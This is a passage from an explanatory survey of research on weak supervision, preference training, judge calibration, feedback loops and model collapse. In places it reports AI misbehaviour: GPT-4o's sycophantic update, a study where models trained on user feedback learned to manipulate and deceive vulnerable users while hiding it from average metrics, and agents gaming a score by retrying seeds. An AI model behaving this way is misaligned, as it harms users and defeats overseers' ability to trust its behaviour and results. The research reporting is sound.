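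$$P(\mathcal N(U)\mid A)>c\,P(U\mid B),$$

where $\mathcal N(U)$ is the set of all neighbours of items in $U$.

Suppose a teacher mislabels 200 of 1,000 positive reviews, $c$ is 0.5, and a student copies 100 of the wrong labels. The neighbours of those 100 reviews then include more than a quarter of the 800 correctly labelled reviews. A perfectly robust student gets those wrong too, so it gains 100 agreements with the teacher and loses more than 200. Copying therefore raises the training loss. More generally, if a share $\alpha$ of the labels is wrong, copying raises the loss when $c>\alpha/(1-\alpha)$, which is 0.25 here. If a perfect rule is available and there are only two classes, the trained student copies at most a share $q$ of the wrong labels.

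The same reasoning applies to items without labels. Suppose expansion with $c=0.5$ also holds between the unlabelled reviews and the correctly labelled ones. If a perfectly robust student errs on 4% of the correctly labelled reviews, it errs on at most 8% or a share $q$ of the unlabelled ones, whichever is larger. Lang and colleagues prove their bounds for students that are robust only on average, a more realistic assumption.

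The word-counting student fails because it isn't robust. Replacing "incredible" with "amazing" changes its prediction. Expansion can also fail, even when the student is very good. If the teacher mislabels all sarcastic reviews, and most neighbours of a sarcastic review are also sarcastic, the student can copy these mistakes while staying mostly robust. A more capable student may recognise sarcasm better and therefore copy the mistakes more accurately. Annotators who approve every confident falsehood create the same problem. Lang and colleagues report evidence that expansion holds on real data, but describe their experiments as limited in scope.

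### The best teacher may not be the most accurate

Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, work out exactly what a student inherits in a simpler model. The student is a linear function of fixed features, and the error is the average squared difference from the truth. They split the teacher's error into a part $e_\parallel$ that the student's features can represent and a part $e_\perp$ that they cannot. Let $A$ now be the error the student would have after training on unlimited correct labels. Then

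$$\text{student's error}=A+\|e_\parallel\|^2,\qquad \text{teacher's error}=\|e_\parallel\|^2+\|e_\perp\|^2.$$

The student has lower error than its teacher exactly when $\|e_\perp\|^2>A$. In one of their examples, the teachers' average error is 5 in two situations, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other. This would happen if $A$ were 2 and the student inherited 1 unit of error in the first situation and 4 in the second. A developer who picks the most accurate teacher may therefore not get the most accurate student.

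*Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (2026) finds a similar condition for networks whose first layer is random and fixed. In some cases, the student improves on its teacher exactly when one part of the target function is negligible compared with the teacher's error.

Developers can't check such conditions with unlabelled data alone. Li and Cai construct two worlds with the same inputs, teacher labels and trained students, but different true labels. The student's error is 3 lower than its first teacher's in one world and 1 higher in the other. Without any correct labels, every procedure for deciding whether the student has improved on that teacher is wrong at least half of the time in one of the two worlds. A few correct labels can be enough to decide. A developer choosing how much weight to give each of $m$ teachers has to determine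 at most $m-1$ unknown quantities, however many features the student has. These results don't cover fine-tuning a whole network, because the trained network is then no longer a linear function of the labels.

*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, describes a recent experiment at Anthropic that also involved correct labels. A model with 0.5 billion parameters taught one with 4 billion which of two chat answers is better. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods, and the best recovered 23% of the gap. Nine AI agents based on Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for a combined 800 hours, and their best method recovered 97%. Another of their methods, which recovered 78%, uses the teacher's confidence and the student's initial prediction to estimate the chance that each weak label is wrong, then trains the student on the corrected probabilities.

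The agents could not see the correct labels, but they could submit predictions as often as they liked and learn how much of the gap they had recovered. Each score gave information about the correct labels, and agents exploited this by trying random seeds until one scored well. Developers supervising a model on tasks beyond human ability would have no such scores to guide their search. Wen and colleagues applied two of the methods to mathematics and programming, and only one worked on both. They also tried a method in the production training of Claude Sonnet 4, where it gained 0.5 points, which could be due to chance.

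### Spending comparisons on repairing answers

These experiments mostly concern classification. Fine-tuning a chatbot uses written answers and comparisons between answers, and both can be unreliable. Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt (2025), in *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More Than Preference Optimization Under Weak Supervision*, tested what happens when both are. A small model wrote answers for a larger model to imitate. Another version of the small model then chose between pairs of the larger model's own answers, and they trained the larger model on these choices with DPO. The tasks were school mathematics, database queries and following instructions safely.

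Imitation worked fairly well, and the larger models became more accurate than the answers they had imitated. DPO then added little or nothing, which the team attributes to over-optimisation. Training exploited the annotator's mistakes when the penalty for moving away from the starting model was weak, but a strong penalty kept the model from moving far enough to unlearn the errors it had learned through imitation. DPO did improve the same poorly trained model when the comparisons were always correct.

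Their alternative, iterative label refinement, uses the comparisons to improve the training answers. It splits the training set in half, trains a model on each half and has each model answer the other half's prompts, so that no model repeats an answer it has memorised. The annotator then compares each new answer with the existing one, and the new answer replaces the old one if the annotator prefers it, up to 15% of the set per round. The team then retrains the original model from scratch on the revised set. The table shows accuracy on school mathematics when a 2-billion-parameter model supervises a 7-billion-parameter one.

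| Use of the comparisons | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 35.9% | 35.2% | 34.6% | 34.1% |
| Iterative label refinement | 36.5% | 37.4% | 38.5% | 37.9% |

Three variants of DPO, two of them designed for noisy comparisons, scored at most 36.0% in every round. Their designs suit random mistakes, but a small model's mistakes are systematic.

Ye and colleagues argue that the training answers improve as long as the annotator picks the better answer more than half the time. This holds only if the new answers are at least as accurate as the old ones. Let $a$ be the share of existing answers that are right, $b$ the share of new answers that are right, and $t$ the chance that the annotator picks the right answer when only one of the two is right. If the two answers' mistakes are independent, replacement raises accuracy when

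$$t\,b(1-a)>(1-t)\,a(1-b).$$

If existing and new answers are equally accurate ($a=b$), the annotator has to be right more than half the time. If 40% of existing answers and 30% of new ones are right, it has to be right more than 61% of the time. When the team replaced answers without having the annotator compare them, performance fell on all tasks. They suggest this may resemble the decline of models trained repeatedly on their own text.

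They also tested the method with people, who had one to two minutes to write each of 1,000 answers and up to a minute for each comparison. One worker explained "random forest", a machine-learning method, as a forest missing from maps, and another replaced this with the model's correct explanation. Over two rounds, refinement improved the model more than DPO did. This result may not carry over to RLHF with a separate reward model, which the study did not test.

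### Learning from the difference between weak answers

Geng and colleagues seem to find the opposite, that preference training works well with weak data. They started from the same 8-billion-parameter model as Tülu 3's developers, but had a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model write the preferred answers and a 1.5-billion-parameter one write the rejected answers, with no judge comparing them. The 8B model's average score rose from 57.2 to 63.4, slightly above the 63.0 it reached with GPT-4o's labels. The 3B model's own average was 57.5, about the same as the 8B model's before this training. Even pairs from the 1.5B and 0.5B models, which average 45.8 and 34.3, raised the 8B model's score to 59.3.

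Their explanation, the delta learning hypothesis, is that a model can learn from the difference between two answers even if neither is better than what it already writes. In a simple test, they used answers with a fixed number of section headings. Llama 3.2 3B normally wrote 5.9 headings per answer. After imitating answers with three headings, it wrote 4.4, but after training to prefer three headings to two, it wrote 81. The preference taught it to write more headings without setting a limit, which is useful when more of something is better and harmful otherwise.

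Their theory uses logistic regression, in which each model is a direction in space and its accuracy depends only on the angle between its direction and the true one, $\theta^*$. Let $y_c$ and $y_r$ be the labels, 0 or 1, that the better and the worse teacher give to an item $x$. Making a label $y$ more probable pushes the student by $(y-p)\,x$, where $p$ is the student's predicted probability of a 1. Training raises the probability of $y_c$ and lowers that of $y_r$, so $p$ cancels and the push is $(y_c-y_r)\,x$. For normally distributed items and teacher directions $\theta_c$ and $\theta_r$ of length 1, the average push is

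$$\frac{\theta_c-\theta_r}{\sqrt{2\pi}}.$$

Its component along $\theta^*$ is proportional to $\cos(\theta_c,\theta^*)-\cos(\theta_r,\theta^*)$. This is positive whenever the preferred teacher is more accurate than the other teacher, even if the student is more accurate than both.

The rest of the update comes from the teachers' mistakes and moves the student perpendicular to the correct direction. Suppose the student is right 79.5% of the time, the teachers are right 66.7% and 59.7% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. Stopping at the best moment raises the student's accuracy to only 79.6%, and training forever lowers it to 55%. If the teachers share most of their mistakes, the shared part cancels in the subtraction. With a cosine of 0.9 between the two teachers, the best accuracy is 80.5%. This may be a reason to take both answers from the same family of models. The theorem explains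 why the direction is right, but it doesn't predict gains as large as the six points in the experiment.

Training a model to prefer better answers over worse ones doesn't always improve it. An 8-billion-parameter model got worse when it was trained to prefer the answers of a 72-billion-parameter model to those of a 32- or 14-billion-parameter one. The probabilities it assigned to both the preferred and the rejected answers fell during training, and Geng and colleagues suspect that it was learning to avoid answers better than its own.

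### Confident annotators

Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026), in *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, weaken the annotator instead of the answers. They train models with 125 million or 0.5 billion parameters on 30% of a set of human comparisons, then have them label the other 70%. These annotators agree with the human labels only about 65% of the time. The method gives each label a weight of

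$$2\sigma(\Delta)-1,$$

where $\Delta$ is the difference between the scores that the annotator gave to the two answers. If the annotator puts the chance that its choice is right at 55%, the weight is 0.1. At 95%, it is 0.9.

DPO trained with this weighting scored higher than DPO trained on all of the human labels in seven of eight comparisons. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model averaged 70.6% over four datasets with the weighted labels and 65.1% with the human ones. In the eighth comparison, a 1.3-billion-parameter model on the combined Anthropic dataset scored 69.9% with the weighted labels and 71.9% with the human ones. A small model can smooth out some random disagreement between human annotators, and the weighting favours pairs with a clear winner.

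The evidence that weak annotators beat people is less solid than it appears from these figures. The score is the share of prompts on which a reward model rates a model's answer higher after preference training than before. The starting models differed because each had first been trained to imitate the answers its own annotator preferred, so a higher score could reflect a worse starting model. No people judged the results, and each figure comes from a single run.

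### How far the findings conflict

| Study | Who wrote the answers | How the pairs were ordered | Result of preference training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ye and colleagues | The model in training | By a small, unreliable model | Little or no gain |
| Geng and colleagues | Two other small models | By the size of the model that wrote them | Average up from 57.2 to 63.4 |
| Afzali and colleagues | Mostly other language models, for existing datasets | By a small model, weighted by confidence | Usually a higher score than with human labels |

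Weak answers and weak comparisons are different problems. Geng and colleagues used weak answers, but ordered them fairly reliably, matching GPT-4o's preference 80.5% of the time. Consistent with this, DPO worked in Ye and colleagues' test with perfect comparisons, even though the model had learned from bad answers. Geng and colleagues also began with a model that had already learned from good answers, so it had fewer errors to unlearn.

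The results of Ye and colleagues are harder to reconcile with those of Afzali and colleagues, since both used unreliable comparisons. Both found that confidence helps. In the mathematics experiment, one round of DPO reached 36% with the most confident 15% of comparisons and 32% with all of them, but even the confident comparisons stopped being useful in later rounds. The difference between the tasks may explain this. A small model may be confidently wrong about a mathematics answer, but it can judge tone and form, which may have more effect on a reward model's score for a chat answer. Running all three methods on the same models and on tasks with known answers would test this explanation.

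### Correcting a judge with a few human labels

Developers who have some trusted labels can use them to correct an estimate based on a larger number of model-made labels. Suppose a judge model rates 80% of 20,000 answers as acceptable. People check a random 200 of these answers and accept 70%, while the judge accepts 78% of the same 200. The judge's acceptance rate is 8 points too high on the checked answers, so the corrected estimate for the whole set is 72%.

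To see why this works, let $J$ be the judge's verdict on an answer and $Y$ a person's, with 1 for acceptable and 0 for unacceptable. The average of $Y$ equals the average of $J$ plus the average of $Y-J$. The judge's verdicts on all $N$ answers give the first part, and the $n$ checked answers give the second:

$$\hat\theta=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}J_i+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}(Y_i-J_i)=0.80+(0.70-0.78)=0.72.$$

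Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced this method in 2023 as prediction-powered inference. If the checked answers are a random sample, the estimate is right on average no matter how biased the judge is. Ye, Zhou and colleagues add a correction of the same form to the training loss of a reward model.

The estimate's precision depends mostly on how often the judge and people disagree. Suppose the judge accepts an answer that people reject in 10% of all cases, and rejects one that they accept in 2%. The standard error is then 2.4 points, compared with 3.2 for the 200 human labels alone. If these shares are 19% and 11%, the judge's acceptance rate is still 8 points too high, but the standard error rises to 3.8 points, so the developers would have got a more precise estimate from the human labels alone.

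A weight $\lambda$ on the judge's contribution prevents this:

$$\hat\theta_\lambda=\bar Y_n+\lambda\,(\bar J_N-\bar J_n),$$

where the bars are averages over the checked answers ($n$) or all answers ($N$). Setting $\lambda$ to 1 gives the estimate above, and setting it to 0 ignores the judge. With the best weight and unlimited verdicts from the judge, the variance is $1-\rho^2$ times that of the human labels alone, where $\rho$ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and people's. A correlation of 0.7 therefore roughly halves the number of human labels needed.

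### The limit for judges no better than the model

In 2024, Dorner, Nastl and Hardt proved that a judge no more accurate than the model it evaluates can at most halve the number of trusted labels needed.

The calculation is short for questions with two possible answers. Suppose the evaluated model is right with probability $a$, and the judge is just as accurate. The most useful pattern of mistakes for such a judge is to catch all of the model's wrong answers and reject an equal number of right ones. All the answers it accepts are then right. It rejects a share $2(1-a)$ of the answers, and half of those are right, so the uncertainty about them is as large as it can be. The variance that remains once the judge's verdict is known, compared with the variance without a judge, is

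$$\frac{2(1-a)\times\frac14}{a(1-a)}=\frac{1}{2a}.$$

The judge can therefore reduce the number of trusted labels needed by a factor of at most $2a$, which is never more than 2. If an evaluation needs 1,000 trusted labels without the judge, it still needs at least 556 with the judge for a model that is right 90% of the time, and at least 714 for one that is right 70% of the time. A less accurate judge saves fewer labels, as long as it does better than chance.

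The limit matters most when developers evaluate a new model that is better than any available judge. It doesn't apply when checking is easier than answering. In the earlier example with a disagreement rate of 12%, the judge misjudges 12% of the answers, while the model gets 30% wrong, so larger savings are possible. The theorem is also about measuring a model's accuracy. It doesn't limit what a student can learn from a weak teacher's labels, because the student can draw on knowledge from pre-training.

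### Sending people the likely mistakes

For training data, people can correct individual labels as well as the average. Reinforcement learning from targeted human feedback (RLTHF), a 2025 method, sends them the labels most likely to be wrong. A language model first labels all the comparisons, and developers train a reward model on its choices. A label is suspect if the reward model scores the rejected answer above the preferred one or gives the two similar scores. People relabel the suspect comparisons, the developers retrain the reward model, and the process repeats. RLTHF's developers report matching the results of full human annotation on two datasets with 6–7% of the human labels.

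Suppose a model labels 10,000 comparisons and gets 2,000 wrong. If the reward model flags 1,500 of the labels and 1,200 of those are wrong, having people correct them lowers the error rate from 20% to 8%. Checking 1,500 random comparisons would fix only about 300 mistakes and leave an error rate of about 17%.

The saving depends on mistakes that stand out from the other labels. If the annotating model always prefers longer answers, the reward model learns this preference too and scores the longer answer higher, so those comparisons are not flagged. People then never see the mistakes that do the most damage. The flagged labels also can't be used for the simple prediction-powered correction, because they are not a random sample. In the example, people overturn 80% of the flagged labels, although only 20% of all labels are wrong. To measure label quality, a team still has to check a random sample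 of all the labels, including those that were not flagged.

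## Feedback loops through users and later training data

A deployed model can change the items to be labelled, as well as which labels developers see. If it affects only which labels they see, the items stay the same, and a random check can still reveal the model's mistakes. But people who use a chatbot every day may come to prefer its style, and text it wrote may end up in the next crawl of the web. Labelling everything wouldn't undo this, since the labels would describe people and text the model has already altered. Premise 4 of the argument for label-efficient theory concerns such changes.

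### Predictions that change what they predict

A bank that expects an applicant to default may charge a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call such predictions performative. Textbook theory has a single data distribution $D$. In their framework, each model with parameters $\theta$ produces its own distribution $D(\theta)$ once people act on its predictions. Its real loss is therefore

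$$\mathrm{PR}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{Z\sim D(\theta)}[\ell(Z;\theta)],$$

where $Z$ is an example. The best model minimises this quantity. In practice, developers tend to retrain on whatever data the last model produced:

$$\theta_{t+1}=\arg\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{Z\sim D(\theta_t)}[\ell(Z;\theta)].$$

A model is stable if retraining on the data it produces returns the same model. No other model does better on that data, but another model might do better on the data it would produce than the stable model does on its own.

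Let $x$ be the share of a chatbot's answers that flatter the user. Suppose people get used to flattery and reward it more as they see more of it, so that the retrained model's share is $x'=0.2+0.5x$. Over three rounds of retraining, a model that starts with no flattery goes to 20%, 30% and 35%, and one that always flatters goes to 70%, 55% and 47.5%. Both approach 40%, because each round halves the distance to it. With a slope of 1.2, the share goes from zero to 20%, 44% and 73%, and would pass 100% in the next round. The gap between two models with different starting shares then grows by a fifth each round.

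Perdomo and colleagues prove a general version of this. Let $s$ be the sensitivity of the data, meaning that moving the parameters by some distance moves the distribution by at most $s$ times as much. Let $\beta$ limit how fast the gradient of the loss changes, and let $\gamma$ be the least curvature of the loss. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance between two models by at most $s\beta/\gamma$, so retraining settles at a unique stable point if

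$$s<\frac{\gamma}{\beta}.$$

For the loss $\tfrac12(y-x)^2$, both $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are 1, so the condition is that the slope is below 1. Retraining can fail to settle if any of the assumptions is missing. For example, suppose all drivers avoid a road when an app puts the chance of a jam at 50% or more, and all take it otherwise. An app that retrains on yesterday's traffic will alternate forever between predicting a 100% and a 0% chance of a jam. The loss of a large neural network doesn't have the required curvature, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that retraining a chatbot will settle.

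Retraining can also settle on a model that doesn't have the lowest loss. In another of their examples, outcomes move towards the forecasts. A feature $X$ is $+1$ or $-1$, the model forecasts a probability of $0.5+\theta X$, and the true probability is $0.5+\mu X+s\theta X$. With $\mu=0.2$ and $s=0.25$, the stable model has $\theta=0.27$. For $X=1$ it forecasts 77%, which matches the true probability. The model with the lowest loss has $\theta=0.4$ and forecasts 90% for $X=1$, when the true probability is 80%. Its squared error is still lower (0.170 against 0.179) because its exaggerated forecasts make people more predictable, so minimising the loss measured after people respond can favour a model because it changes their behaviour.

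The stable point can even be the worst one. Suppose a tutoring model pitches its explanations at level $x$, and users' skill $y$ then becomes $0.8x$. Developers want the level to match users' skill and want that skill to be high, so the loss is $\tfrac12(x-y)^2-\tfrac12y^2$. Retraining takes the current skill as given and lowers the explanations to match it. Skill then falls to 80% of the new level, and with repeated retraining both shrink towards zero. But once skill has adjusted to level $x$, the loss is $-0.3x^2$, which is highest at zero. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) describes a case in which retraining converges to the worst model when $s$ is between $\gamma/(2\beta)$ and $\gamma/\beta$.

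These results assume that developers see the whole distribution. With finite samples, the guarantee needs on the order of $1/(s\delta)^m$ examples per round, where $m$ is the number of values in each example and $\delta$ is how close the model should get to the stable point. With ten values, $s=0.4$ and $\delta=0.1$, that is about $10^{14}$ examples. This is a worst-case upper bound, but it suggests how many more labels learning can require when the model affects the data it is trained on.

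The framework also assumes that the same model always produces the same data distribution. This means that people's responses don't depend on earlier models and that nothing else in the world changes the data. *Partially Performative Prediction* (Lee and Zrnic, 2026) relaxes the second assumption by letting the distribution depend on both the model and an outside process that changes over time, and analyses when retraining can keep up with that process.

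### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a case in which users' ratings helped make a model worse. It reports that an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT made the model noticeably more sycophantic. The model tried too hard to please users, flattering them, validating their doubts, fuelling their anger and urging impulsive actions.

The rollout started on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI had decided the behaviour was unacceptable, and it changed the model's system prompt that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT then had 500 million weekly users, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first account of the incident.

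In that first account, OpenAI attributed the sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback. According to the later account, the update combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data and an additional reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that these changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It also said that user feedback can favour agreeable answers and probably amplified the shift. OpenAI reports no experiment that separates the effects of the changes, so it is unclear how much of the shift came from the ratings.

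Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but changes like this can still be harmful in combination. Suppose the main reward signal scores a candid answer 0.3 higher than a flattering one, and two changes each shift the total by 0.2 towards flattery. With either change alone, the candid answer still scores 0.1 higher, but with both it scores 0.1 lower.

OpenAI's tests before launch mostly looked good, but none of the tests it used to decide whether to deploy a model was specifically for sycophancy. In a trial with a small number of users, people seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway. The trial measured ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. A user who enjoys flattery will favour it in these measures as well as in the new reward signal, so a good trial result was poor evidence that the signal had not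 misled the training.

OpenAI has since said that it will test for sycophancy, treat behaviour problems as reasons to block a launch, and give more weight to long-term satisfaction. Measuring long-term satisfaction would help with answers that people later regret, but it might not help if people gradually come to like being flattered.

### Experiments with user feedback

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and colleagues (2024) used reinforcement learning to train language models on feedback from simulated users, and the models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive those users. Even when only 2% of the users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify and target them while behaving properly with the rest. Further safety training, or using another model to filter out bad answers, helped in some settings but led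 to subtler manipulation in others.

A model can learn to manipulate vulnerable users even if they are only 2% of all users. Suppose everyone approves honest answers 60% of the time, while vulnerable users approve manipulative ones 90% of the time and other users only 20%. Manipulating everyone would reduce approval to about 21%, but manipulating only the vulnerable users would raise it from 60% to 60.6%. Training rewards that small gain, though a team watching the average would hardly notice it. If the team read 100 random conversations, there would be a 13% chance that none involved a vulnerable user.

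Simulated users may be easier to manipulate than real ones. These experiments and the GPT-4o incident also cover only half of the loop, the effect of people's ratings on the model. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) cites studies of the other half, the effect of models on people. In these studies, help from language models altered the tone, vocabulary and meaning of people's writing, biased writing assistants shifted users' opinions, and AI assistance made people's creative output less diverse. These findings make a full loop plausible, but they don't show that the people affected went on to give labels that made later models worse.

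### A reward model trained on its policy's answers

A feedback loop can form even if the annotators never change. Developers often retrain the reward model on answers from the current policy to limit over-optimisation, but *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) shows how this can entrench a mistake.

In a toy example, a reward model multiplies an answer's length by one learned weight. Short answers have length 1 and a true value of 1, and padded ones have length 3 and a true value of 0.5. After training on short answers, the weight is 1, so padded answers score 3 and the policy switches to them. Retraining on padded answers lowers the weight to one sixth. The reward model now correctly scores padded answers, the only kind the policy writes, at 0.5. But it would score short answers at only 0.17, so the policy keeps padding, and its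 answers remain worse than the short ones it wrote before.

Keeping the old answers doesn't help here because the reward model is too simple to score both kinds correctly. With equal numbers of old and new answers, the best weight is 0.25, and padding scores higher, 0.75 to 0.25. Gauthier and colleagues likewise found in small experiments that collapse was particularly likely when the reward model could not represent the true utility.

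A policy that anticipated the retraining would compare the scores that answers get afterwards, which are 1 for short answers and 0.5 for padded ones. Gauthier and colleagues prove that such a policy maximises

$$\tilde r(x,y)=r(x,y)+\langle\bar g,\ I(x,y)\rangle.$$

Here $r$ is the current reward, $I(x,y)$ is the shift in the reward model's parameters from adding one more copy of answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and $\bar g$ is the direction of shift that most increases the policy's average reward. If the reward model overrates an answer, new labels will correct it, so the added term is usually negative. Their method adds an approximation of this term to policy training. They report that it prevented collapse in simulations and with a one-billion-parameter Llama model.

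The main analysis assumes that the new labels show the true utility. If an answer also misleads annotators, retraining will raise its score, and the added term will favour it. The method corrects the reward model's mistakes about what annotators prefer, but not the annotators' own mistakes.

### Model collapse

Models also affect later models through the text and images they generate. Model collapse is the gradual loss of quality or variety when each model trains on the output of earlier ones. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) attributes it mainly to a progressive loss of information about the real data.

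The effect appears even in a very simple model. Fit a bell curve to 100 numbers, draw 100 new numbers from the fitted curve, fit a curve to those, and repeat. The usual fit measures the spread around the sample's own average, which is always at least as close to the sample as the true average is. The fitted variance is therefore too small by a factor of $1-1/100$ on average. After 100 generations, the expected variance is

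$$\left(1-\frac{1}{100}\right)^{100}\approx0.37$$

of the original. Most runs do worse. The median is about 13%, because a few runs in which the variance stays high raise the average. Multiplying each estimate by 100/99 makes it correct on average, but the median still falls to about 36%. Meanwhile, the centre of the curve moves at random, typically by 0.8 of the original standard deviation.

Rare material disappears in a similar way. If a generation's sample happens to contain no documents of a rare type, a model trained only on that sample can't recover that type.

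With a million samples per generation, the bell curve would lose only about 0.01% of its variance in 100 generations. Sampling error of this kind therefore reduces variance slowly in a large corpus, although a language model must estimate far more than a mean and a variance. Other errors, such as overproducing the most probable wording, can narrow the output faster.

### Replacing data or adding to it

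Shumailov and colleagues studied models that train on their predecessors' output in a 2023 paper that made model collapse widely known. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) points out that much of the early work assumed that new data replace the old. But old web pages mostly remain available when new ones appear.

The difference is easy to calculate for a model that estimates an average. Let each batch have the same size and add an independent error of variance $v$. If every batch replaces the last, all the errors add up, and after $t$ generations the variance is $tv$. If developers keep everything, generation $i$ combines one new batch with $i-1$ old ones. The new batch is centred on the current estimate, so only $1/i$ of its error enters the next one. The total variance is then

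$$v\sum_{i=1}^{t}\frac{1}{i^2}<\frac{\pi^2}{6}v\approx1.64v.$$

Gerstgrasser and colleagues prove a similar limit for linear regression. They also discuss an intermediate case, in which developers discard the old data but generate $i$ times as much for generation $i$. The table shows the error variance relative to the first model's.

| Generation | Replace, same amount | Replace, growing amount | Keep everything |
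|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | 1.63 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 7.5 | 1.64 |

At generation 100, only 1% of the accumulated data are real, yet the error has barely grown since generation 10. *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (2024) argues that combining real and synthetic data also benefits many other kinds of statistical model.

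Keeping all the data is still worse than training on the original data alone, which would leave the variance at 1. A developer would get a variance of 1.64 from 61% of the original sample, so adding the synthetic data is equivalent to discarding 39% of the real data. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) makes the same point, citing work by Kazdan and colleagues. Accumulation limits the damage from synthetic data that developers can't identify, but it gives them no reason to add synthetic data they could leave out.

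To test this on language models, Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained models with 9 to 125 million parameters on TinyStories, a set of simple children's stories. Each model generated a dataset of the same size to train the next. With replacement, the loss on the original stories rose from one generation to the next, and by the eighth generation a 125-million-parameter model was producing made-up words such as "possibilitant". With accumulation, the loss stayed the same or fell. Larger synthetic datasets slowed the decline under replacement but didn't stop it, so the extra text alone doesn't explain why accumulation did better. The loss rose faster when sampling favoured the models' most probable words.

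The team's results were less reassuring for image models trained on faces, where accumulation slowed the rise in error but didn't stop it. The generated faces still varied in major features such as gender, but no longer seemed to include details such as glasses. Average error can therefore look acceptable even when a model has stopped generating rare features.

*When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026) also holds that collapse is inevitable under full replacement but that accumulation can be stable. *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* (2024) calls for exponentially less synthetic than real data, which seems to contradict the claim about accumulation, but it applies a stricter standard. It requires later models to stay close to the first one, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues require only that the error doesn't grow without limit.

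### Keeping the outputs that people prefer

People rarely publish everything a model produces. Midjourney, an image generator, offers four pictures for each request, and users choose which to enlarge. The JourneyDB dataset contains only enlarged pictures. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) analyses what happens when each new model trains on outputs chosen this way.

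Suppose a model writes in two styles equally often, and users who see one answer in each style choose the first 60% of the time. Each round, the model writes pairs of answers and its successor trains on the chosen ones. If the first style has a share $p$, its next share is

$$p'=p^2+2p(1-p)\times0.6.$$

Repeated selection raises the share from 50% to 55% after one round, 89% after ten and 99% after twenty. The users' tastes never change, and when they choose between the two styles, they still pick the second 40% of the time.

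In the general model, a user picks among $K$ outputs with probabilities proportional to $e^{r}$, where $r$ is an output's reward. When $K is large, each round multiplies an output's probability by $e^{r}$ and rescales the total to 1, so $t$ rounds multiply it by $e^{tr}$ before rescaling. Ferbach and colleagues note that the resulting distribution is also the solution of RLHF with a penalty of strength $1/t$ for moving away from the first model. Repeated selection therefore works like RLHF with a penalty that weakens each round, although nobody trains a reward model or records the rejected outputs.

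They also prove that the average of $e^{r}$ rises in each round by at least

$$\frac{K-1}{K}\cdot\frac{\operatorname{Var}(e^{r})}{e^{r_*}},$$

where $r_*$ is the highest reward available. The gain depends on how much the rewards still differ, and selection uses up those differences. In the end, only outputs with the highest reward remain.

In an experiment with small photographs, a model generated 50,000 images per round, 2,500 of them were selected, and the model was retrained. When the selection favoured images that a classifier recognised as airplanes, the model came to produce almost nothing else. When it favoured any image that the classifier recognised with confidence, the proportions of the classes still became more and more uneven, although this rule was not meant to favour any class. Some classes are easier to recognise, and selection amplified that difference.

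### What fresh or checked data can prevent

Adding original data in each round limits the concentration. If half of every training set in the two-style example comes from the original balanced data, the first style settles at 55% instead of 100%. If only a tenth does, it settles at 79%. The average reward still rises, but by less. In their experiment with confident images, Ferbach and colleagues used one selected image for every two real ones. The classes stayed roughly balanced while the average reward rose and then levelled off.

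Their guarantee has a stricter condition. Let $\lambda$ be the ratio of selected to original data. If $\lambda$ is below $1/(K-1)$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original distribution never exceeds $-\ln(1-\lambda(K-1))$. With four options ($K=4$), the condition requires fewer than one selected sample for every three original ones. At one for every five, the divergence is at most about 0.92.

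Automatic checks narrow the output in a different way. A pass-or-fail reward is the same for all passing answers, so selection doesn't favour one over another. Suppose 30% of a model's answers solve a problem correctly by one method, 10% solve it by another and 60% are wrong. Ferbach and colleagues' theorem implies that repeated selection raises the two methods' shares to 75% and 25%, preserving their ratio. If a sixth of the wrong answers also pass, the shares settle at 60% and 20%, and the remaining 20% of answers are wrong. The theorem ignores sampling error, which can make the rarer method disappear.

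Wei and colleagues model the other half of the loop, in which people's preferences move towards what the model produces. If preferences are fixed, selection leads to whichever outputs people liked best at the start. If they can change, any output can become the only one the model produces, provided it starts with a large enough advantage in both the model's output and people's tastes. Once that has happened and people have come to prefer that output, neither the model nor their preferences change again. High ratings at that point don't show that people would have chosen it at the start.

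They prove that enough reference data leads to a single outcome regardless of the starting point, but their condition is extremely strict. If $\eta$ is the share of selected synthetic data and $\tau$ is how sharply people choose, it requires

$$\eta\left(2e^{2\tau}(2+e^{2\tau})+4\tau e^{4\tau}\right)<1.$$

For $\tau=1$, the synthetic share must be below 0.3%. The main experiments use $\tau=5$, where the limit is about one synthetic example in ten billion.

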